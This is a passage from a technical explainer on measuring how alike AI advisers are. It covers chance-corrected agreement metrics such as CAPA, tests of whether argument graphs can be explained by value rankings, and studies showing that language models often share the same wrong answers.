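| CAPA | (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) | 0.31 |
| Correlated wrong answers | 6/30 | 0.20 |
| Correlated wrong answers, corrected for tempting options | (0.20 − 0.067)/(1 − 0.067) | 0.14 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer. It is high here mainly because both models are usually right. The *same-wrong-answer rate* avoids this problem by including only questions that both models get wrong. If each model picked at random among the three wrong options, the rate would be about 33%, so 60% suggests that the models are similar in more than accuracy. But the rate is based on only ten questions, so one different answer would change it by ten percentage points. With more accurate models, there would be even fewer questions to count.

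The next three measures share one formula, (*O* − *E*)/(1 − *E*), where *O* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they agree completely. The measures differ in what they count as agreement and how they estimate *E*.

*Cohen's kappa* estimates chance agreement from how often each party uses each category. This makes sense for labelling arguments, because "attack" means the same thing for every pair of arguments, but it makes little sense for multiple-choice tests, where option B on one question has nothing to do with option B on the next. If each model in the example chooses all four letters equally often, they should agree by chance on 25% of questions, and kappa is 0.68. Suppose someone reorders the options so that the right answer is always A, and the models still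 choose the same answers as before. Both now choose A 80% of the time. If their errors are spread evenly over the other letters, the expected agreement rises to 65.3% and kappa falls to 0.31.

*Error consistency*, which researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, estimates chance agreement from the models' accuracy instead. It counts the models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 68% in total. The observed figure is 80%, so error consistency is (80 − 68) / (100 − 68) ≈ 0.38. Its weakness is that it ignores which wrong answer each model gives, so it would still be 0.38 if the models had given different wrong answers on all ten questions they both got wrong.

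### How CAPA corrects for accuracy

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) designed CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix this. CAPA uses the same general formula, but it counts different wrong answers as disagreement and can use the probability each model gives to every option.

The observed agreement *O* is the average over all questions of

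*p*₁(*a*)*p*₂(*a*) + *p*₁(*b*)*p*₂(*b*) + … ,

where *p*₁(*a*) is the probability that the first model gives to option *a*, *p*₂(*a*) is the probability that the second model gives to it, and the sum runs over all the options. This is how often the models would agree if each picked its answers at random according to its own probabilities.

The expected agreement is

*E* = *m*₁*m*₂ + (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂)*w*.

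Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If the models are independent, *m*₁*m*₂ is the chance that both are right, and (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) is the chance that both are wrong. When both are wrong on a question with *n* options, the chance that they pick the same wrong option is 1/(*n* − 1), if all wrong options are equally likely. The last factor, *w*, is the average of 1/(*n* − 1) over the test.

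When a model's probabilities aren't available, as with many commercial models, Goel and colleagues give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0, so *m*₁ and *m*₂ become the models' accuracies. In the example, *E* = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653, and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.31. If the models had given different wrong answers on all ten questions that both got wrong, *O* would be 0.70 and CAPA would fall to 0.13. For questions without fixed options, Goel and colleagues drop the second term of *E* because they assume that two independent models would almost never give the same wrong answer. In the example, that would raise CAPA from 0.31 to 0.33.

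CAPA doesn't reach −1 even for models that disagree as much as possible. For example, two models that are each 80% accurate must agree on at least 60% of the questions, because each is wrong on only 20%. The lowest CAPA they could get is therefore about −0.15. Goel and colleagues note this limit and suggest a rescaled version for uses such as comparing preferences.

When CAPA is calculated from probabilities, a model can even score 0 against an exact copy of itself. Suppose a model gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of the other three on every question. The observed agreement between the two copies is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. The expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 × 1/3, which is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. This is the intended result, because two random draws from this model would agree no more often than draws from two independent models with the same accuracy. A low score can therefore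 come from uncertainty as well as from different knowledge. Comparing each model with itself, as with repeated runs of an adviser, shows how much of a low score is due to uncertainty.

CAPA also needs an answer key, because *E* depends on accuracy. It therefore can't be applied to questions without one, such as whether to ban diesel cars. Kappa is more suitable for a set of recommendations with fixed categories, such as "ban" and "don't ban".

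### Tempting wrong answers

Wrong options are rarely equally attractive. Two models with little else in common may both choose a wrong option that reflects a popular misconception. For a four-option question, CAPA sets the chance rate of two models picking the same wrong option, when both are wrong, at one third. Any agreement above that rate counts as similarity between the models.

Tieman and Markou allow for this with a measure they call correlated wrong-answer agreement. Each model answers each question five times, and they compare every answer from one model with every answer from the other, making 25 pairings per question. They discard the pairings in which both answers are right and measure the share of the rest in which both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is A. One model answers A twice and B three times, and the other answers A twice, B twice and C once.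 Both are right in 2 × 2 = 4 pairings, which leaves 21, and both answer B in 3 × 2 = 6, so the measure for this question is 6/21 = 0.29. For a whole test, Tieman and Markou add up the pairings from all questions before dividing. With one answer per question, the two models in the main example score 6/30 = 0.20.

To find out how tempting the wrong options are, they look at all the other models in the study. For each question they calculate the chance that two wrong answers drawn from those models are the same. If the other models gave 20 wrong answers, 16 of them B and 4 of them C, the chance is (16 × 15 + 4 × 3)/(20 × 19) = 0.66, about twice what CAPA would assume for four options. They average this chance over the questions that both models under comparison got wrong at least once, and call the average *h*. The expected agreement is then

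*E* = *h* × *e*₁*e*₂/(*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₁*e*₂),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The corrected score again follows the formula (*O* − *E*)/(1 − *E*).

In the example, both error rates are 0.2, so the fraction is 0.04/0.36 = 0.11. Suppose *h* is 0.6, so that when both models in a pair are wrong, the other models pick the same wrong answer exactly as often as these two do. Then *E* is 0.067 and the corrected score is 0.14. This whole score comes from the two models being wrong on the same questions, since both were wrong on 10% of questions, where independent errors would give 4%. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure mixes this effect with any tendency to pick the same wrong answers.

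Errors can also coincide because some questions are harder than others. For example, two models might always get the easier half of a test right and each get 60% of the harder half right, with independent errors there. Each is 80% accurate overall, but both are wrong on 8% of the questions, twice the 4% expected by chance from their overall accuracy. Their error consistency is 0.25, even though their errors coincide only because both models find the same questions hard. CAPA and the corrected wrong-answer measure would also be above zero, because they too estimate chance from each model's average over the whole test.

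Whether to make these corrections depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know if two models learned the same mistakes from the same sources should correct for tempting options, and ideally for difficulty too. For a patient who asks for a second opinion, the uncorrected figure of 0.20 is closer to what they need to know, because two advisers that fall for the same popular misconception are no better for the patient than two that learned it from the same website. CAPA and the wrong-answer measure rank pairs of models in much the same order. On eight multiple-choice tests, Tieman and Markou found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 between the corrected versions.

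### The same answer for incompatible reasons

All the answer measures count two advisers as agreeing if both recommend the diesel ban. Coste-Marquis and colleagues give an abstract example that fits the diesel debate well, in which two parties accept the same conclusion for conflicting reasons.

The first adviser considers the objection that artisans can't afford new vehicles (B). It replies that the city can give them grants (C), and adds that the grants would leave no money for new charging stations (so C attacks E). The second adviser considers the objection that charging stations are scarce (D). It replies that the city can build more (E), and adds that building them would leave no money for grants (so E attacks C). Each has answered the only objection it considered, so both recommend the ban.

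If each adviser adopts the other's view of the argument it had not considered, their graphs differ by only two attacks, C on E and E on C, but the ban fails in both. The first adviser has spent the money on grants, so it has no reply to the shortage of charging stations, while the second has spent it on charging stations and has no reply to the artisans.

Merging the graphs doesn't settle whether the ban succeeds. Coste-Marquis and colleagues look for the graphs with the smallest total distance to the two parties' graphs, and four of them tie. One contains both of the disputed attacks, one contains neither, and the other two contain one each. If they instead minimise the larger of the two distances, only the graph with both attacks and the graph with neither remain. The ban succeeds only in the graph with neither, where the city can afford grants and charging stations together. The council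 therefore needs to find out whether its budget covers both, a question that two matching recommendations would not have raised.

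## Testing whether one set of facts can explain different attack graphs

The two councillors who disagree about diesel cars started from the same eight attacks but kept different ones. Someone who saw only their final graphs would have to work out whether one set of attacks and two rankings of values could have produced both. Airiau and colleagues developed a test for this that uses only the graphs.

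### How a ranking of values cancels attacks

The test builds on Bench-Capon's model, which adds three things to Dung's arguments and attacks: a set of values, a function *val* that gives each argument one value, and a party's preferences among the values. In this model, X defeats Y if

X attacks Y, and the party does not strictly prefer *val*(Y) to *val*(X).

An attack therefore succeeds if the party ranks the two values equally or has no preference between them. It always succeeds if both arguments promote the same value. For example, no ranking can cancel C's attack on B, because both arguments promote social fairness.

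The first councillor could have defended either side if all eight diesel attacks had counted. But she ranks environment and infrastructure first, which cancels three of the attacks, so she can defend only the position for the ban.

Some arguments stand however the values are ranked. Suppose A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, where A and B promote fairness and C promotes health. If health ranks higher, B's attack on C fails, so C stands. If fairness ranks higher, C's attack on A fails, so A defeats B and C still stands. Bench-Capon calls arguments like C *objectively acceptable*. Two advisers who share these facts should both accept C, whichever value each puts first. The diesel case has no such argument, because the first councillor rejects its arguments B, D and F and the second rejects the other four.

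### The test

Airiau and colleagues call a group of graphs *rationalisable* if a single *master attack relation* could have produced all of them, given one assignment of values to arguments and a ranking of those values for each system. Each system starts with the master attacks among the arguments it knows and drops those that its ranking cancels. The remaining attacks must match its reported graph exactly.

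If there is no limit on the number of values, the test has four steps.

1. Collect every attack that at least one system reports. This is the master relation.
2. For each system, list its omissions, which are the master attacks between arguments it knows that it doesn't report.
3. Check that the omissions don't form a cycle.
4. Check that no attack the system keeps links the two ends of a chain of omissions. If it omits X→Y and Y→Z, for example, it must not keep X→Z.

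The graphs are rationalisable if every system passes steps 3 and 4. Let *M* be the master attacks among the arguments a system knows, and *K* the attacks it keeps. The system passes both steps if *M* ∖ *K* contains no cycle and *K* shares no attack with (*M* ∖ *K*)⁺, the set of all links that follow from chaining omissions.

The two councillors' graphs pass the test. Together they contain all eight attacks. The first omits B→A, F→E and F→G, and the second omits G→F. In neither list does one attack end at the argument where another begins, so there are no cycles or longer chains to check. The test doesn't require knowing which value any argument promotes.

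### Why the test works

A ranking can cancel attacks but can't create them, so the master relation must contain every attack that any system reports. Adding an attack that no system reports can't help, because every system whose graph includes both arguments would then have to cancel it. The collection from step 1 is therefore the best candidate.

When the number of values is unlimited, each argument can have its own value. This loses no generality, because a system can still rank two values equally, while sharing a value would prevent it from ranking the two arguments differently. Each system's ranking can then be worked out separately, because the master relation and the assignment of values, which are all the systems share, are fixed.

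A system that omits X→Y must rank Y's value above X's. Its omissions therefore can't form a cycle, because it would have to rank some value above itself. If it omits both X→Y and Y→Z, it must rank Z's value above Y's and Y's above X's, and therefore Z's above X's. That ranking also cancels X→Z, so the system can't report X→Z. Every system therefore has to pass both checks.

Passing them is also enough. We can build a ranking by putting Y above X for each omission X→Y, adding whatever follows by chaining, and leaving every other pair of values uncompared. This ranking cancels all the omissions. It could cancel an attack the system keeps only if a chain of omissions linked the attack's two ends, which step 4 has ruled out.

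### Graphs that fail

In the first failing case from Airiau and colleagues, three arguments attack one another in a circle. Suppose three garages send the council emissions figures. Garage A argues that B's figures are unreliable, B argues the same about C's, and C about A's. One adviser accepts all three objections, and another accepts none. Here each adviser ranks the garages by how much it trusts them, and Airiau and colleagues mention such trust as another reason why parties discard attacks. To dismiss all three objections, the second adviser would have to trust B more than A, C more than B, and A more than C. No ranking allows that, so the two graphs can't come from the same master relation.

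The second case uses only two arguments, F (avoid extra spending in a financial crisis) and G (spend what is needed on pollution). One adviser reports that F attacks G, another that G attacks F, and a third that neither attacks the other. If the third accepted the same facts as the others, it would have to rank economic viability above the environment and also the environment above economic viability. It may instead assume that the national government will pay, which would remove the conflict, but that is a different view of the facts.

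Any two of these three advisers would pass the test. The first and second have opposite rankings, and the third has only one attack to cancel when paired with either of them. A researcher who compares systems two at a time would miss the problem.

### Ties and incomparable values

Some graphs pass only if the test allows a party to be unable to compare two values. Suppose argument A promotes thrift, B promotes beauty and C promotes safety, and that A attacks B, B attacks C and A attacks C. One adviser reports all three attacks, and another reports all except A→C. The second adviser's graph passes if that adviser ranks safety above thrift but can't compare beauty with either.

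It would fail if it had to compare every pair of values. It keeps A→B, so it doesn't rank beauty above thrift, and it keeps B→C, so it doesn't rank safety above beauty. With a complete ranking, it therefore couldn't rank safety above thrift and would have to keep A→C, but it dropped that attack.

*From Contexts to Values* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) gives a quick check for complete rankings. For every attack X→Y that a system keeps, X must rank at least as high as Y, and for every attack it omits, Y must rank strictly higher than X. A suitable ranking exists unless these requirements form a loop that contains at least one "strictly higher". The example has such a loop, because thrift must rank at least as high as beauty, beauty at least as high as safety, and safety strictly higher than thrift.

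Their main problem is stricter still. They study a single set of attacks that can succeed or fail depending on the circumstances, such as an emergency or routine planning. If each circumstance stands for one AI system, the question is again whether one assignment of values can explain every graph. But they require a strict order, so two arguments can rank equally only if both promote the same value, and all the systems share the same assignment of values.

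This can turn a pass into a failure. Suppose the second adviser in the garage example dismisses only A's objection to B. The graphs pass the test from Airiau and colleagues, because the first adviser can trust all three garages equally while the second trusts B more than A. If different values cannot tie, the graphs fail. The first adviser's full circle of successful attacks then forces all three arguments to share one value, so the second adviser has no way to cancel A's attack on B.

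Sadowski and Chudziak's algorithm finds such conflicts by merging values only when necessary. It starts with a separate value for each argument. For each system, it works out which values must rank above which, and merges any values whose required rankings form a circle. It repeats this until no circles are left. It reports a failure if a merged group ever contains an attack that some system cancels. For *n* arguments, *m* attacks and *k* systems, the running time grows at most in proportion to *n*²*k* + *nmk*. Sadowski and Chudziak checked the algorithm against an exhaustive search on all 547,795 possible cases with three arguments and up to three circumstances, and the results always agreed.

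### Limiting the number of values

When the test can use any number of values, it can produce strange explanations. If one adviser leaves out E's attack on D, the test can account for the omission by assigning the two arguments different values and ranking D's higher, even though both arguments are about infrastructure. A researcher may prefer an explanation that uses only a few values, but finding one can be much harder.

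| Restriction | Difficulty according to Airiau and colleagues |
|---|---|
| No limit on values | polynomial |
| Researcher fixes each argument's value in advance | polynomial |
| At most two values, all systems know the same arguments | polynomial |
| At most two values, systems may know different arguments | open |
| Limit of three or more, all systems know the same arguments | open |
| Limit of three or more, systems may know different arguments | NP-complete |

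A *polynomial* problem can be solved in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Solutions to an *NP-complete* problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds them quickly in every case.

The hardness proof starts with any set of arguments and attacks. For each pair of arguments, it adds a system that knows only those two and reports no attack between them. For every master attack, some system must then rank the target's value strictly above the attacker's, so the two arguments need different values. Explaining all the graphs with three values is therefore the same problem as colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no two connected points match, which is NP-complete.

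Unlike a comparison of a few advisers, the proof requires many systems that each know only two arguments. With seven arguments and four values, there are only 4⁷ = 16,384 ways to assign the values, so a computer can try them all. The limit is a practical problem only for much larger graphs.

The third question Airiau and colleagues left open concerns a single graph with a fixed master relation, a limit on the number of values, and values that may be incomparable. The same problem is polynomial if the ranking must be complete. No later paper seems to have settled any of the three questions. Slides from a 2016 talk on their work mention a polynomial algorithm for two values that doesn't require all systems to know the same arguments. However, the slides mark it as "not in paper", and their 2017 article still lists the case as open. Sadowski and Chudziak's algorithm doesn't help, because it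 puts no limit on the number of values.

### Arguments that a system leaves out

Step 2 ignores any attack that involves an argument the system never mentions, which amounts to assuming that the system was unaware of the argument. The system might instead have considered all the arguments, cancelled some attacks, and reported only part of the result. Airiau and colleagues prove that both assumptions lead to the same verdict if the researcher may fill in the unreported attacks in any way that helps. The verdicts can differ once the researcher adopts a rule for interpreting what the system leaves out.

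One rule treats a system that leaves out an argument as accepting every attack involving that argument. This doesn't change the verdict if the number of values is unlimited and some pairs of values can be left unranked, but it can make some graphs fail the test if every value must be ranked against every other.

The opposite rule, that a silent system rejects all those attacks, is much harsher. Suppose one adviser reports that F and G attack each other, and another gives a short answer that leaves F out. Under this rule, the second adviser counts as omitting both F→G and G→F. Those two omissions form a cycle, so the second adviser fails the test merely for giving a short answer.

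A third rule treats the missing arguments as taboo, so a system may not report any argument that shares a value with one it leaves out. In the diesel table, only F promotes economic viability, so an adviser could leave out F because it avoids that value. It couldn't leave out G for the same reason and still report A, because both promote the environment.

Airiau and colleagues tried these rules on an example with three parties and six arguments that Coste-Marquis and colleagues had used in their work on merging. If the parties are unaware of the missing arguments, or accept all the attacks involving them, two values are enough to explain the graphs. The taboo rule requires five. If silence means rejection, no number of values can explain the graphs.

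For AI advisers, the first reading is the safest default, since a model may leave out an argument only because the prompt asked for three. A researcher who can still question the systems doesn't need to choose a reading, because they can show each adviser the arguments it left out and run the test on the answers.

### What a pass is worth

A single graph always passes, because the researcher can use the graph itself as the master relation and rank all values equally. Graphs with no arguments in common also always pass, since no system has any omissions. If one adviser talks only about artisans and another only about charging stations, the researcher can't tell from a pass whether they share any facts.

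Even when two advisers know the same arguments, the test can be very easy to pass. Suppose one adviser reports all eight diesel attacks and the other reports one of the 2⁸ = 256 possible selections of them. The only cycle in the diesel graph is between F and G, and no attack links the two ends of a longer chain, so the second adviser fails only if it omits both F→G and G→F. The other 192 selections (75%) pass, including the one that contains only F→G.

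The test is harder to pass if the researcher fixes the values in advance. With the values in the diesel table, only 34 of the 256 selections (13%) pass. For example, the second adviser can no longer drop C's attack on B or E's attack on D, because the two arguments in each pair share a value.

Dense graphs are also harder to explain. Sadowski and Chudziak generated random attacks and measured how often their stricter version succeeded. With two circumstances, it succeeded in 10.5% of cases with three arguments, but only about 0.003% of those with five. Adding a third circumstance reduced the rate for three arguments to 1.5%. These low rates don't make a pass in the diesel case more impressive, because the diesel graph is much sparser. In the master relation, 19% of its ordered pairs of arguments had an attack, compared with an average of 80% in the random cases with two circumstances. Sadowski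 and Chudziak also warn that their figures don't cover graphs that researchers extract from text.

A bigger problem is that a factual disagreement can look like a difference in values. The earlier adviser drops F's attack on E because it expects a private company to pay for the charging stations, but the test can explain the missing attack by ranking infrastructure above economic viability. Fixing the values doesn't prevent this, because the ranking is compatible with the table. Fixing the values does help when an adviser drops E's attack on D because new stations would take years to build. Both arguments are about infrastructure, so no ranking can cancel the attack, and the test correctly fails.

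A researcher could distinguish the two explanations for the missing F→E by telling the adviser that the city has to pay for the stations itself and asking again. If the attack reappears, the adviser probably left it out because of its assumption about who pays. If the attack is still missing, a difference in values becomes more likely.

The test also can't detect factual differences inside the arguments. Two advisers might both say that charging stations are scarce, one because it believes the city has 50 and the other because it believes the city has 500 but most are broken. If their graphs match, neither has any omissions, so they pass immediately.

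Other models of argument make some of this content visible. *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2020) represents each argument by the assumptions and rules that lead to its conclusion. In the paper's example, Alice can travel by plane or by train. A researcher can see that both arguments assume an air-conditioned vehicle and that each conclusion contradicts the other's choice of transport. If Alice chooses the train, the method infers that she prefers it to the plane. But the method takes the assumptions and rules as given, so it recovers what a person prefers and doesn't test whether two people start from the same facts.

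### What a failure is worth

A single labelling mistake can make a graph fail the test, and labellers often make several in a graph of this size. Suppose a researcher compares the second councillor with an adviser that reports all eight diesel attacks. The councillor cancels G's attack on F because he puts economic viability first. If the extractor also misses F's attack on G in the councillor's graph, he appears to omit both attacks, and his graph fails the test.

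An invented attack can do the same to someone else's graph. Suppose the extractor wrongly adds an attack from A to B to the second councillor's graph. The attack then enters the master relation. The first councillor knows both arguments but doesn't report this attack, so it counts as an omission. She has already cancelled B→A, so her omissions now form a cycle, even though her own graph was correct. A researcher should therefore check by hand the attacks that cause a failure, and count how many labels would have to change to change the verdict.

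If the labels are right, a failure means that the systems don't differ only in how they rank values. Airiau and colleagues suggest several possible causes: the model of preferences may be wrong, the parties may interpret the arguments differently, or they may disagree about which value an argument promotes. The last can cause a failure only when the researcher has fixed or limited the values. When the values are unlimited, one adviser may think the argument about artisans promotes fairness and another may think it promotes economic viability, but the test can give the argument its own value and let each adviser rank that value separately.

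A failure is often more useful than a pass because it points to particular attacks. For F and G, the obvious next step is to ask the third adviser whether it really sees no conflict between them. Airiau and colleagues propose running the test during online debates, so that the platform can ask such questions as soon as an inconsistency appears.

### When only the conclusions are known

An adviser may say which arguments it accepts without saying which attacks it recognises. *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation* (Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known attack graph and a list of which arguments a party accepts, rejects or leaves undecided, and examines whether any ranking of the arguments could produce that list. It considers four rules for what happens when the target of an attack ranks higher than the attacker, and finds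 that most versions of the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

In one version, a failed attack turns around, so that the target defeats its attacker. A ranking then exists if and only if three conditions hold:

- No attack connects an accepted argument to another accepted argument or to an undecided one.
- Every rejected argument attacks an accepted argument, or an accepted argument attacks it.
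- If some arguments are undecided, every connected group of them contains a cycle.

An adviser that must accept or reject each of the seven diesel arguments can produce 128 possible lists, and six of them meet the conditions. Two of the six are the positions for and against the ban from the original example. In a third, the adviser accepts only A and F, concluding that the city should ban diesel cars and avoid extra spending. This adviser rejects the objections about artisans and charging stations because it ranks the ban above them, without expecting the city to solve either problem.

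Two advisers with any of these six lists could share the same attack graph. But Zaninotto and colleagues take the graph as given, so a match shows only that the given attacks could explain an adviser's conclusions. The adviser might have reached them from quite different attacks.

### Combining several graphs

Work on combining graphs often assumes common ground. Lisowski and colleagues, for example, assume that the parties share the same arguments, values and attacks, and differ only in how they rank the values. The test can show when this assumption cannot hold.

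In one example, three experts rank the four diesel values, and a majority vote on each attack keeps six of the eight attacks. The ban fails in the resulting graph, which could also come from a single ranking that puts economic viability first, followed by fairness, the environment and infrastructure.

But a majority vote can produce a position that none of the advisers could hold on these facts. Suppose three advisers assess the garages' three objections, and each accepts a different one. Each adviser's graph is explicable, and so are all three together. But each objection gets only one vote out of three, so the majority graph contains none of them, and no ranking can cancel all three.

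Lisowski and colleagues prove that this also applies to rules other than majority voting. Suppose a rule decides each attack separately and keeps every attack that all parties accept. If it always produces a graph that some ranking can explain, it must copy one party's graph. The proof relies on Arrow's theorem, which sets similar limits on voting rules.

Airiau and colleagues suggest combining the rankings instead when the graphs pass the test, and looking for another method when they fail. But a graph may not show the whole ranking. The second councillor's graph doesn't show whether he prefers fairness or infrastructure, because no attack connects arguments with those two values. The combined result can therefore depend on which ranking the researcher picks for him.

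### Language models

No published study appears to have applied the rationalisability test to language models. The closest work infers a model's values from what it writes. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) asks models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that promote the values they prefer most. GPT-4o then extracts the arguments and labels each with one or more of 301 values. The study uses the order of the arguments to estimate how the model ranks these values.

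A ranking of the adviser's values from a separate experiment could make a pass more informative. If an adviser drops F's attack on E, and its ranking from other questions also puts infrastructure above economic viability, it is more credible that values explain the dropped attack. If the ranking puts them in the opposite order, the adviser may well have a different view of who pays for the stations. The method would need to be adjusted somewhat, because Bench-Capon's model allows only one value per argument. The order of a model's arguments might also reflect how it was told to write, so a researcher should check that the ranking stays the same when the prompt changes.

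## How often models agree on facts, and what their agreement is worth

Most of the evidence on whether models share facts comes from multiple-choice tests rather than from arguments. The wrong answers on these tests are the most informative. Two models that both give the right answer may have learned it from different sources, but two that often choose the same wrong answer probably have something in common. Shared wrong answers are also dangerous for users, who may stop checking when two advisers agree.

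### Shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models using answers that two public leaderboards had collected. Stanford's HELM leaderboard included models from 15 companies and used questions with four options. Most questions on the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, had ten options.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
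|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Rate if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Some pairs of models agreed much more often than average. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, unsurprisingly, since one appears to be an extension of the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Someone who asked both for advice would have received nearly the same advice twice.

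The same study had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This is weaker evidence about shared facts, because a rating also depends on what the rater values in an applicant.

Newer models share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions without internet access. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 60% from HELM, because it may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. By that measure, two models guessing at random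 among three wrong options would score 67% on average.

### Accurate models make similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic of a pair of models mattered, holding the others fixed. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the rate rose to about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 7 points, sharing a base architecture added 8, and the same increase in accuracy added 5. A user who picks the leading models of two companies may therefore get advisers whose mistakes are more alike than those of two average models.

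Accurate models might agree more often because of which questions they still get wrong. They already answer the easy ones correctly, and the remaining questions may have one especially tempting wrong option. Goel and colleagues tested part of this explanation with CAPA, their measure of similarity corrected for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks, and also within individual subjects. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend. But CAPA does not correct for tempting wrong options, so these may still explain part of it.

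The Colombian results suggest the same thing, but less clearly. When Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they gave the same answer, the four strongest models were in the same group, though they came from four different companies. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more often with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, this comparison used raw agreement, which is not adjusted for accuracy. Gemini answered 90.5% of the questions correctly and Opus 86.9%, so they had to agree on at least 77%.

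### Predicting which models fail together

If company names are a poor guide to independence, a sample of each model's writing may be a better one. Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how much one model's response helped a compression program to shorten another's. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of response *x*, and *C*(*xy*) is the compressed length of *x* and *y* joined together, the distance between them is

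(*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}.

Suppose two responses each compress to 1,000 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 1,100 bytes, the second response adds little new information, and the distance is 0.1. If it compresses to 1,700 bytes, the distance is 0.7.

Part of this distance comes from which characters the models use rather than how they arrange them. To remove it, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again, and kept only the differences that the shuffled text could not predict. They interpret the remaining differences as a sign that the processes generating the text differ, but these differences don't show how the models were trained.

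They then compared this distance with the models' shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Pairs with more distant writing shared fewer failures. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after they adjusted for the models' accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The corrected score for shared failures fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant.

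Differences in meaning were a much worse guide. The score was 0.141 for the pairs whose responses were most alike in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs whose responses were least alike. So two advisers that write about different things in reply to an open-ended prompt may still get the same factual questions wrong.

The compression measure is useful for choosing candidates, but a correlation of −0.216 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Even the most distant pairs shared more failures than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou compared only pairs and did not test whether a panel of distant models gives better answers.

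### What a second adviser's agreement tells a user

The table shows the downside of these shared errors. It compares the two models from the earlier example, each 80% accurate on 100 four-option questions, with two equally accurate models whose errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Errors in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 |
| Same wrong answer | 1.3 | 6 |
| Different answers | 34.7 | 24 |
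| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 98% | 92% |
| Chance that the first adviser is right when they disagree | 46% | 42% |

The chance that an agreed answer is right is the number of questions both models get right, divided by the number on which they agree. In the example that is 70/76, or 92%, compared with 80% for one adviser alone. But an agreed answer is about four times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the models' errors were independent. If the models shared all their errors, the second opinion would add nothing, and an agreed answer would be right only 80% of the time.

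If a second adviser disagrees with the first, the chance that the first is right falls from 80% to 42%, which is a good reason to look for a source outside both systems.

On hard questions, agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that two advisers are each right half the time, that whether one is right on a question doesn't depend on whether the other is, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on HELM. Out of 100 questions, they would agree on the right answer 25 times and on a wrong one 15 times, so an answer they agree on would be right about 63% of the time.

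Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well agreement indicates correctness on hard questions. In the main part of the study, 53 people on a graduate computing course collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition. A model's agreement with itself only weakly predicted whether its most common answer was right, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, the largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

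Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The expected rates below assume that each model's wrong answers have the same overall mix of letters but are distributed randomly across the questions.

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected rate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
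| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus, the strongest of the three. Each rate is based on at most 15 questions, and Ding describes the comparison as exploratory.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how often agreed answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the same main answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48 to 63%). When it agreed with either Haiku or Sonnet, ten of the shared answers were wrong (34 to 45%). When it agreed with Opus, six were wrong (21 to 27%). GPT-4.1 alone was wrong on about half of the GPQA questions, so its answers were less likely to be wrong when a Claude model agreed, but still not safe to rely on.

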